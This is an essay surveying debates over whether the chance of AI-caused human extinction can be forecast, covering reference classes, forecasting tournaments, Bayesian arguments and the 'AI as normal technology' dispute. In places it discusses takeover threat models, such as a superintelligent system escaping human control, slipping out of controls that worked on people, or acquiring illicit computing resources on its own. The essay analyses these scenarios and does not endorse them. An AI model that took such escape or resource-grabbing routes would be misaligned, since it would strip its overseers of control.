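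Physicists also use condensates to imitate the expansion of the universe, which should create particles. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) argues that results from these experiments carry over to the early universe, because quantum field theory in curved spacetime is well tested there. It contrasts this with the dispute over black holes, where critics say that the theory's validity is itself in question. Someone who accepts this distinction can trust one analogue experiment and doubt another for a reason unrelated to skepticism.

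Crowther and colleagues would question the evidence from cosmology. The main test is the pattern of slight density differences in the early universe, which fits quantum field theory in curved spacetime if the universe briefly expanded very rapidly. But a rival account based on string theory makes the same currently measurable predictions without using that theory. The disagreement is about the strength of the evidence for one theory, and more observations could settle it.

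Observations could also settle whether black holes emit the radiation Hawking predicted. The Fermi space telescope, in orbit since 2008, has looked for it from small black holes that may have formed in the early universe. Crowther and colleagues say that if astronomers detected this radiation directly, dumb holes could become ordinary experiments that physicists could use to learn more about real black holes.

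## Forecasting an AI catastrophe without a reference class

People arguing about AI policy often cite estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Most risk estimates rely on a reference class, a set of past events whose frequency suggests how likely a new one is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class and that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of its probability. Like Hume's Philo on the origin of the universe, they think the event is too unlike anything people have observed for experience to be a guide. But they also specify which forecasts they trust, so we can check whether their reasons for doubt apply to those too.

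### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by induction, by deduction or by an appeal to judgment. Insurers use induction when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city, and they can narrow the class by age or type of car. In *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, Sherlock Holmes uses deduction. He can say that the chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. A forecaster who appeals to judgment gives a number without showing how she reached it and asks people to trust her because her earlier forecasts were good.

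Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI extinction differs from other events only in how hard it is to forecast from past cases. Past tosses of a coin are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers it counts, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to forecast this way. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI extinction much harder still. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent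 AI or lose control of it.

The trusted case is the risk from asteroids. Nobody has seen an impact big enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Data from nuclear tests and a few assumptions from physics indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and ruin agriculture.

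Narayanan and Kapoor accept a forecast of an event that has never happened only if a reliable model connects it to events people have observed. For AI, the closest they find to such a model is a set of estimates that assume a machine would need about as much computation as a human brain. They consider these assumptions much shakier than those behind asteroid forecasts, and the estimates don't cover loss of control.

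A reader who commented on the essay noticed another difference between asteroids and AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect one, and then estimate how much deflection would reduce it. But AI is dangerous only if people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful, so it is hard to say even in principle what the risk from AI would be "without precautions".

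### The 2022 tournament

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting things like political events, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent, with a quarter at 1 percent or more and a quarter close to zero.

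Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecasters' written reasons are more revealing than the numbers. One suggestion was that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, despite prizes for persuading others. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

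The institute has since checked the tournament's short-range questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that if we trust either group, it should be the superforecasters, because they have usually outperformed specialists. The institute's finding weakens that advice for questions about AI capabilities. It is much weaker evidence about extinction forecasts, since someone can misjudge an AI's test score and still be right that people will keep control.

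### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

Even if forecasters can't explain their numbers, their track records might show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records wouldn't reveal whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports the true probabilities, but G never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. F and G forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

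They then ask how many forecasts we would need for a 95 percent chance that F scores better than G. The answer is about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome.

1. Let ε be G's lowest forecast, here 0.01. F and G differ only on events less likely than ε, which are a fraction ε of the total.
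2. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly ε by the logarithmic score and ε² by the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is roughly ε² and ε³.
3. Each score also depends on luck, with a variance of about 0.1. After N forecasts, luck moves the average by about √(0.1/N).
4. This has to be much smaller than F's advantage, so N must grow as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

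The arithmetic is right, but the test is weak because it mixes the rare events in with many ordinary ones. Suppose we instead collect 300 independent events to which G gave 1 percent. If G is right about them, the chance that none will happen is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If they are really one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none will happen, and 300 forecasts, instead of a hundred million, will give us good reason to think that G exaggerates.

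But the 300 events would have to be things like dam failures and coups, and G might forecast dam failures accurately and still exaggerate the risk from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a forecaster who is very good at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. The problem with track records is therefore mostly the one Narayanan and Kapoor started with, that AI extinction resembles no past event.

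### John Smith's life expectancy

The reference class problem is older than the debate about AI. Suppose we want to know the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to sixty-one. We could use the survival rate for fifty-year-old Englishmen, for people with tuberculosis, or for people who live on his street. These rates differ, and he belongs to all three groups.

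Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that most theories of probability have a version of the reference class problem, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for frequentists, who identify a probability with how often something happens in a class. The classical theory, for example, divides the possibilities into equally likely cases, but the probabilities depend on how we divide them. Some subjective theories avoid the problem by letting people hold any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another, but Hájek objects that these theories can't explain why anyone should use probabilities to guide action.

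Hájek proposes that probabilities are always conditional. On this view, John Smith has one probability of reaching sixty-one given that he is an Englishman of fifty, and another given that he also has tuberculosis, but he has no unconditional probability of reaching that age. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which probability John Smith should use when he plans his retirement.

One companions-in-guilt argument is that if a forecast is worthless whenever nobody can name the one correct reference class, then life insurers' forecasts are worthless too. This refutes anyone who rejects AI forecasts for that reason alone. But Narayanan and Kapoor agree that there is never one clearly correct class. They object that the choice of class matters far more for AI than for car insurance.

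Calling a probability a personal degree of belief doesn't do much to solve the reference class problem either. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) argues this about medicine, where a doctor who reports her own confidence about a patient still has to decide which objective considerations count. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many individual predictions at once, as a lender might for all its applicants, but can't solve it for any one person. AI forecasters can't use this remedy because extinction from AI is a single case.

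### An attempt to build the classes

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, concedes that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented, but thinks it fits loosely into several reference classes. One is the arrival of much more intelligent species. Depending on which species and regions he counts, such arrivals wiped out between 0 and 67 percent of other species, with a weighted average of about 6.7 percent. Another class is things that people have plausibly said could end humanity, such as asteroids, supernovas and engineered diseases, for which the highest estimate is 0.056 percent. He also considers product recalls, accidents with present AI systems, and the share of resources that governments and companies control.

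Past inventions are harder to use, because none has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which works as if we had already seen half an extinction and half a harmless invention. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/(*n* + 1). With 49 inventions the estimate is 1 percent, and with 4 it is 10 percent. The result depends on how finely we divide the history of technology and, as he admits, on the starting assumption.

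The historical record could also mislead us because nobody can observe a past in which humanity died out. Some writers say this makes catastrophes look rarer than they are, just as interviewing only survivors makes a war look safer than it was. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues there is no such bias.

Freitas-Groff combines his reference classes in different ways and gets starting estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He means them to be adjusted in light of other arguments. The highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, whereas choosing a different class of drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20 percent. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the two cases differ greatly, but it counts against their claim that the proposed classes are uninformative.

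One objection is that people on each side will pick the class that suits them, which forecasters call reference class tennis. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others and that the exercise shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. His estimates rise the more he relies on what humans did to other animals, so people can argue about that comparison directly.

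### Probabilities for one-off events

Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends assigning probabilities to events that will happen only once, if at all, partly because probabilities make communication clearer. A team of engineers may think a landing on Mars before 2050 is very unlikely. "Very unlikely" could also describe people reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, but the chances of these events differ greatly. Percentages let people say how unlikely they think each one is.

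Alexander also describes Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record. Suppose they say there is a 17 percent chance that the president will be impeached. An oil trader who uses that number will do better in the long run than one who guesses, even though the impeachment either happens or doesn't. Alexander thinks it would be silly to deny that this number is the chance of impeachment.

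Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him that one-off events can have probabilities. Samotsvety's number is valuable because many of the group's earlier forecasts were right. Nobody has a comparable record on human extinction, so the example doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

In Alexander's view, a probability doesn't describe how much the forecaster knows. He would say 50 percent for a fair coin, for a coin that is biased in an unknown direction, and for a process he knows nothing about. But how much the forecaster knows matters to a policymaker. After ten heads in a row, we should still say about 50 percent for a coin we know to be fair, but much more than 50 percent for the biased one. A government that hears "3 percent" needs to know whether next year's evidence could easily change it to 0.03 percent or 30 percent.

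He adds that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. Most people reject that figure, which he takes to show that they do know relevant things, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. That conclusion is reasonable, but the rule of saying 50 percent when you know nothing isn't. Someone who knows nothing about AI also knows nothing about whether it will rule us or ignore us. If each of these three outcomes gets 50 percent, the total is 150 percent, although at most one of them can be the final outcome. Hájek raises this difficulty for the classical theory of probability.

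### Radical uncertainty and an alien starship

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI. Alexander quotes him at length in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen says that nobody at the start of the printing press or the use of fossil fuels really knew what would follow. He thinks humanity was right to go ahead with fire, even though a worrier could have objected that everything would burn. In his view, extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and people who argue about it long enough become pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than a future that works. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

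Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He asks us to imagine astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the earth. Nothing like this has ever happened, and nobody knows what the aliens want, but it would be strange to conclude that there is nothing to worry about. In a version often credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the aliens announce their arrival decades ahead, so we also have time to prepare.

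Counting the possibilities doesn't help us estimate the risk either. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or uranium traders, or they might be long dead. If we listed a hundred such stories and only one ended in our extinction, we could declare the risk to be 1 percent, then halve it by inventing another hundred harmless stories. Alexander says this method assumes, without reason, that all the stories are equally specific and equally likely.

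Alexander argues that each side needs a reason for its choice of reference class. Major inventions have never killed everyone, which suggests a base rate of about zero. But by his count, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which suggests a base rate of about 100 percent for successors. The second inference is hasty, because some of those species may have evolved from their predecessors instead of killing them, but he is still right that each side has to justify its choice.

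Cowen rejects detailed forecasts but keeps a general lesson from history. This can be a reasonable position. A casino can't predict any single spin of the wheel but can predict its profit over the year. Similarly, history might show that the effects of technologies are usually good even though nobody foresees them. But the casino knows that next year's spins will be like this year's, and Cowen's lesson applies to AI only if AI is like printing and fire in whatever made them turn out well. His claim that nobody can foresee AI's effects is also an inference from past technologies, so he can't reject such inferences in general. Alexander is a little unfair to him, since "it will be fine" is Alexander's phrase, and going ahead could be right even if it may not be fine. But then Cowen has to compare the risks of going ahead with the risks of waiting, which requires some idea of how large they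 are.

### Where Narayanan and Kapoor draw the line

Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit this fallacy. They say governments should address the risk, and they recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates of the risk and would help even if it were negligible. They limit their doubt in three ways, some better justified than others.

People who doubt forecasts of AI extinction can use the claim that it differs from other events by degree to limit their doubt in a principled way. A forecast needs past cases like the new one, a reliable model, or a forecaster with a record on similar questions. These conditions would be reasonable even if nobody had ever thought of AI. Asteroid forecasts, insurance and political forecasting each meet at least one of them, so the doubt doesn't spread to ordinary learning from experience.

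Narayanan and Kapoor also say that we can get "qualitative insights" from past technical breakthroughs and catastrophes, but no estimates that a government could defend. This conflicts with their remark that we can learn nothing about the central questions from the reference classes. It is also hard to draw lessons from the past without judging how likely a catastrophe is. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent, they replied that this was about a thousand times higher than they would call optimistic. That implies a threshold of about 0.015 percent, so they have some view about which numbers are too high. They could more consistently say that the evidence allows a wide range of estimates and that nobody should present a single figure from that range as a finding.

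Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor restrict their argument to what governments may do. They think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a forecaster who wants such limits has to explain her estimate. They don't object to forecasts in academic work, and they think companies may find them helpful. Because they place the burden of proof on those who call for restrictions, they examine only the biases that would make estimates too high, such as the tendency of people who think AI will transform the world to become AI researchers.

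This is a familiar principle of liberal politics, but it could also rule out measures that most people accept. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus outbreak some doctors opposed quarantine because, they said, there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that earlier respiratory viruses gave a reference class, but they couldn't say the same about the starship. Suppose a government wanted to stop people from sending their own messages to the aliens until scientists had studied them. Nobody could justify a probability of harm, and reasonable people would disagree about the danger, but many would accept the rule. Anyone whom the messages might endanger could also reasonably reject the belief that sending them is safe. The principle doesn't settle who must justify their choice when either choice imposes something on people who disagree.

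They also claim more than their argument supports. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, and promise to defend this later. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know that restrictions would raise it, unless the claim rests on evidence about how restrictions work in other industries. In that case, people who favor restrictions may use similar evidence.

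### Waiting for experience

Some admirers of Hume argue that we can't settle by thought alone whether AI would cause human extinction. The claim that a superintelligent system would destroy humanity is a causal claim, and Hume held that we learn about causes only from experience. Nobody has any experience of superintelligence. On this view, long arguments from first principles are worth little, and evidence has to come from how AI systems behave. These Humeans usually conclude that people should be less certain, without saying that the risk is zero.

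They still think fears about engineered pandemics are justified, because diseases have killed millions and the tools for changing them exist. They also accept that people are bad at predicting the course of history, since no blacksmith in 1450 could have predicted the semiconductor.

Nobody has experienced an extinction caused by an engineered disease. We fear one because we know about its parts and can reason about how they would combine. If that reasoning is acceptable, a pessimist about AI can point out that people have experience of software that does something its makers didn't want, and of organizations that lose control of powerful tools. It is fair to ask whether those parts would combine into a catastrophe. But requiring that we first see a catastrophe happen would also rule out fear of an engineered pandemic, as Philo's demand would have ruled out inferences about gas particles.

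Greater uncertainty can raise an estimate as well as lower it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that she will later see good evidence for putting the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. Her present estimate should then be at least 0.5 percent, a tenth of 5 percent. If she now says 0.01 percent, becoming less sure should raise her estimate.

### Probabilities that depend on the framework

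A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, presents the objection in mathematical form. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks agree on it, more or less, given the available evidence. The risk from asteroids is canonical, because observations of orbits force everyone toward the same narrow estimate. The risk from AI isn't, according to the post, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power. By Bayes' theorem,

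posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio compares how well each of two hypotheses predicted the evidence. If catastrophe and safety both predict everything that has happened so far, the ratio is close to 1 and the evidence changes almost nothing. For example, suppose one person starts at 10 percent and another at 90 percent, and the ratio is 1.1. They end up at about 11 and 91 percent. With a ratio of 1,000 they would both end up above 99.

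The post illustrates the disagreement using the views of two thinkers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, answered with a parable about a cult that welcomes an asteroid. In the post's example, a new model finds many unknown security holes in software. Someone with a Yudkowsky-like view takes this as a sign that AI is outgrowing our control and raises their estimate of the risk. Someone with a Bostrom-like view may lower theirs, seeing the discovery as a warning that leads governments to act in time. More evidence of this kind could drive the two sides further apart. The post acknowledges in a footnote that Bostrom himself considers risks from 1 to 99 percent and doesn't commit to one.

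Stated this generally, the argument proves too much. Compare the hypothesis that bread always nourishes people with the hypothesis that it nourishes them until tonight and poisons them afterwards. Both predict every meal so far, so the likelihood ratio is 1. We expect tomorrow's breakfast to be safe only because we gave the second hypothesis almost no credence to begin with. A defender of the post can reply that no reasonable framework takes the poison hypothesis seriously, while reasonable people do take both views of AI seriously. This is a good reply, but it relies on the disagreement among informed people, and the formula adds little to that.

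The post also assumes that the evidence fits both views equally well. Arguments about AI catastrophe depend on claims about algorithms, companies and governments, and everyday evidence bears on many of these. The post replies that evidence must favor one side over the other, and that even plentiful evidence may not. That is true, but a failure to favor either side has to be shown case by case. The post is surely wrong that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the disagreement unchanged. If those years included superintelligent systems, they would be strong evidence against a theory on which such systems soon kill everyone.

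The post also objects to how the event is defined. People often define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, because recovery might come later. Any rule that must decide after a finite time will therefore misclassify some futures, and the post gives a proof that reducing these errors requires an ever more complicated rule. Doctors have a similar difficulty with paralysis, which they call permanent after a long enough time without recovery. They are sometimes wrong, but their estimates are still useful. Extinction is easier to recognize than a permanent loss of potential, so the problem affects forecasts of extinction less.

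The post's remedy is for the two sides to find an event that both think would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own, and to agree beforehand that seeing it should raise everyone's estimate of the risk. Their estimates would then move closer together as years passed with or without such events.

Narayanan and Kapoor also favor forecasting milestones, because a forecaster can build a track record on them. Their own example shows how much the choice of milestone matters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined a match by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because we can't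 infer from exam performance even whether AI will replace workers.

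## The claim that advanced AI is exempt from the record of past technologies

Some precedents for AI are reassuring. Electricity took decades to change the economy, regulators made factories and aircraft safer, and no invention has ever taken control away from its inventors. People who expect AI to transform or destroy the world have to explain why they disregard this record. Many answer that advanced AI will differ in kind from every earlier technology. But they often rely on past experience themselves when they argue from the recent growth in AI abilities, so they are selective skeptics as much as Narayanan and Kapoor are.

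### Three ways to escape a comparison

*But AI is Different*, a 2026 blog post by an unnamed author, criticizes this answer. The post lists three reassuring arguments and the usual reply to each.

- People have controlled enslaved populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI systems. The reply is that enslaved people had human goals and limited power, while a superintelligent system would be more capable and more alien.
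- Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly maximize anything, so there is little reason to expect AI to. The reply is that a system with enough intelligence will find something it can maximize.
- No company has fired its programmers to spend the money on computing power, so AI isn't yet improving itself, and progress still depends on building more computers. The reply is that a slightly better system will get around limits that look fixed to us.

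The author finds three moves in these replies. "Reference-class escape" is the claim that superintelligence falls outside every sample of past cases. "Capability-as-universal-solvent" is the assumption that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle. "Disanalogy on demand" is asserting whatever difference from a precedent the argument needs, which is possible because nobody has specified the future system. No evidence from present systems could count against someone who makes all three moves. The author thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent or 50 percent.

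Optimists also treat AI as a universal solvent. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that writers who speculate about AI expect it to act like the alchemists' alkahest, dissolving human institutions and leaving only progress. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because some obstacles have little to do with intelligence. Drug trials take years partly because researchers, however intelligent, have to wait to see what happens to the patients.

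The reply about slavery is better than the author suggests. Slaveholders kept control partly by threatening enslaved people's families and forbidding them to read. Software has no family, and developers train it on much of what people have written. This difference affects whether the old methods of control would work, even though someone may think of it only after hearing the argument. The author doesn't explain how to tell a relevant difference from a convenient one. The claim about programmers can also be checked against evidence, by tracking how companies divide their spending between programmers and computing power.

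### Does the exemption prove too much?

The author also says that the case for exempting AI proves too much. We wouldn't be tempted to exempt the internet or social media. If expecting enormous effects were enough to exempt a technology, people could protect any prediction from historical comparison by making it more extreme.

According to the author, arguments like this have a bad record. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the author quotes at length, notes that the factions of the Russian Revolution argued fiercely about whether Russia was unique but overlooked things that now seem far more important to economic development, such as entrepreneurs and voluntary exchange. The author adds that even with full archives, people still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to GDP, so we should do even worse at deducing the effects of a system nobody has seen.

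A commenter who signs as Luci and claims to be an autonomous AI agent replies that this objection applies equally to the claim that AI is relevantly the same as its precedents, because putting an unprecedented system into a reference class takes as much guesswork as taking it out. Luci concludes that we should be very uncertain, and that uncertainty about a possibly terrible outcome is a reason for caution.

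Luci is right that the objection applies to both sides, though it doesn't make all extrapolation hopeless. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain in one patient after another. But they would have needed to know more about how it worked to predict its effect on an animal with a very different body. Similarly, people who compare AI to slavery have to know why the old methods of control worked before they can say whether those methods would work on software.

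Another commenter accepts that the history of technology is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but not to whether AI will automate all intellectual work. Electricity, television and telephones never did that, but the commenter sees a much clearer mechanism by which AI could. This is a better kind of exemption than the three moves, because people can already observe the mechanism at work, for example when chatbots draft contracts. The commenter also says that conceptual argument is the only way to assess whether AI will disempower humanity. That may be true, but it doesn't make conceptual argument reliable.

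### Electricity, steamboats and self-driving cars

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for relying on the record of past technologies. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal leaves room for large effects, which they expect to take decades.

Their argument depends on separating three stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organizations adopt the products and change how they work. The last stage is slow. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric generators were common but had not yet shown up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam with electricity until they redesigned their buildings around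 production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them.

They doubt that generative AI has spread unusually fast because of the same distinction. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used it, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. But computers were expensive, and most people used generative AI so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

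Safety concerns slow progress further. The program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and within a few hours it played chess better than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but took more than two decades because companies couldn't let them practice freely on public roads. In hospitals, a tool for predicting sepsis missed two thirds of cases, although it had looked accurate in the developer's tests. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and doctors prescribe those when they suspect sepsis.

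Narayanan and Kapoor also use history to discuss competition. Steamboat companies, mines and meatpackers all cut corners on safety until regulators made them bear the costs. They think nuclear power is a better precedent for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not the power stations, since an accident at a power station mostly harms the country that built it. They include a less comforting precedent too, saying some uses of AI will resemble social media, where it is hard to show what caused a harm and regulators acted slowly.

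The comparison with nuclear power depends on leaving out military AI, which they exclude because it involves secret capabilities and dynamics of its own. But armies buy AI from the same companies as civilians do. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, so a military race could affect civilian AI too.

### The most aggressive users

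*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that calculations about what it can't do no longer matter. By itself, this is another argument that could be used to dismiss any historical precedent. But the group also gives specific reasons for thinking that the history of electricity is a poor guide.

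One argument for the exemption is that the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, contracts and training sessions, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT. In one study, 76 percent of doctors said they used it for clinical decisions. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The AI Futures Project attributes this rapid adoption to AI being general and somewhat like a person, so a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal.

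These figures are less damaging than they look. Generators were also common long before factories became more productive, so we should expect AI to be widespread if it is following the same path. To show that it isn't, we would need evidence that firms are already getting much more done without reorganizing.

The AI Futures Project has a stronger argument about who needs to adopt AI. In its scenario, AI laboratories use AI to speed up their own research. These laboratories face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. If their research produces a superintelligent system, it hardly matters how long other businesses take to reorganize. The project agrees that factories will be slower to adopt AI, because somebody has to build robots and refit the buildings.

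They also dispute the lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so nothing about driving requires two decades. Present systems need far more examples than people do, but future systems may need fewer. This is a fair objection to treating two decades as a fixed limit. A reader who teaches motorcycle riding replied that beginners may already have the necessary abilities from evolution and only need to connect them to the controls. If so, the speed at which teenagers learn doesn't show how quickly a machine could learn from scratch.

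### A guide to diffusion but not to catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor repeat in this essay that estimates of AI risk have no useful reference class. The AI Futures Project accuses them of applying this objection inconsistently. For example, nobody has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor take that danger seriously. They also treat nuclear war as a risk that analysts can sensibly estimate, though there has been only one nuclear conflict in 80 years. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more.

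Narayanan and Kapoor's position is more consistent than this suggests, because a precedent can help answer some questions and not others. Several general-purpose technologies have spread through whole economies, and historians know roughly what delayed them. No technology has wiped out humanity or escaped human control, so there are no past cases for calculating how often that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't attach probabilities to their own predictions, so they can say that AI may make work harsher, as the Industrial Revolution did, without claiming to know how likely this is.

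Narayanan and Kapoor give their best defense near the end of the essay. They admit that AI obviously differs from past technologies but assume it is similar enough to follow well-established patterns "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". People reason about next winter's influenza in the same way, and critics can still produce evidence that AI won't follow the patterns. Such evidence would include AI spreading rapidly in consequential tasks, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has seen yet. They say that people should keep tracking how fast new applications spread.

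But they can't easily limit this assumption to diffusion. If we should expect established patterns to continue, one such pattern is that new technologies don't wipe us out. The assumption then gives them a reference class for catastrophe after all, and a very reassuring one. If the assumption doesn't apply to catastrophe, the history of electricity is evidence about how quickly AI will spread, but not direct evidence about how dangerous it will be.

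Narayanan and Kapoor connect the two questions by claiming that the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Slow adoption would then give institutions time to find and correct mistakes. The claim is reasonable for a medical tool, which can't harm patients until doctors use it, but less reasonable for a system that might do harm before anyone deploys it, as a virus can escape from a laboratory that is only studying it. So the history of electricity is a guide to the danger from AI only if that danger depends on widespread use, which the history itself can't show.

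A later critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the same kind of inference. It accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude from this that AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. A technology can spread at the same rate as electricity did and still differ from it in every other respect.

The AI Futures Project is selective about history too. To show that we should prepare early for distant dangers, it lists problems people wish they had tackled sooner: climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the price of housing. But the list leaves out predicted crises that never arrived, which people tend to forget and rarely regret ignoring. To show that AI can surpass the best humans, the project describes how greater geniuses have overtaken those of each earlier generation. The motorcycle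 instructor replied that such improvements usually get smaller over time, as they do in athletics, so this history suggests a limit not far above the present level. He thinks the project should argue instead that AI improves differently, because its progress depends on things like how many transistors fit in a building, and that limit may be very far off.

### Comparing rival generalizations

Each side thus keeps some precedents and drops others, so we need a way to tell when dropping one is justified. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes one in *Induction* (Christiano 2013), a post on his blog Rational Altruist. He notes that human effects on the climate are unprecedented in a sense, "but so is every event". He asks each side to state a general claim that explains the record, and then compares the claims instead of arguing about whether a case is new.

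The comparison uses Bayes' theorem. Each claim gets a starting probability proportional to exp(−K), where K measures how complicated the claim is, so simpler claims start ahead. If L is a claim's likelihood, meaning how probable it makes the record, the odds in favor of claim A over claim B are

exp(K of B − K of A) × (L of A / L of B)

Suppose someone worries that a new technology will cause a catastrophe that has never happened. A skeptic says that such a catastrophe never happens, with or without the new technology. The worrier answers that it wasn't possible before. If either claim is true, the catastrophe was certain to be absent from the record, so the record isn't evidence for one claim over the other. But it is evidence against some other claims, such as that the catastrophe has always had a 2 percent chance of happening each year. If that were true, the chance of getting through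 200 years without it would be only about 2 percent.

The skeptic's claim, "it never happens," is therefore simpler than "it was never possible before," which has to include a description of the new technology and why it matters. If that adds 3 to its complexity, the skeptic's claim is favored by about 20 to 1. However, Christiano also says that we should accept whatever follows from claims we already accept. In 1900 nobody had ever died in an airplane crash, but everybody knew that there were no airplanes, so the claim that such deaths had been impossible added nothing to what people already believed. A skeptic who said that they never happen would have been adding the claim that they wouldn't happen even once people could fly.

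So an exemption that follows from what we know is much easier to justify than one somebody has to invent. The hypothesis that bread will become poisonous tonight is hard to justify because it needs a special date that nothing else we believe gives us reason to expect.

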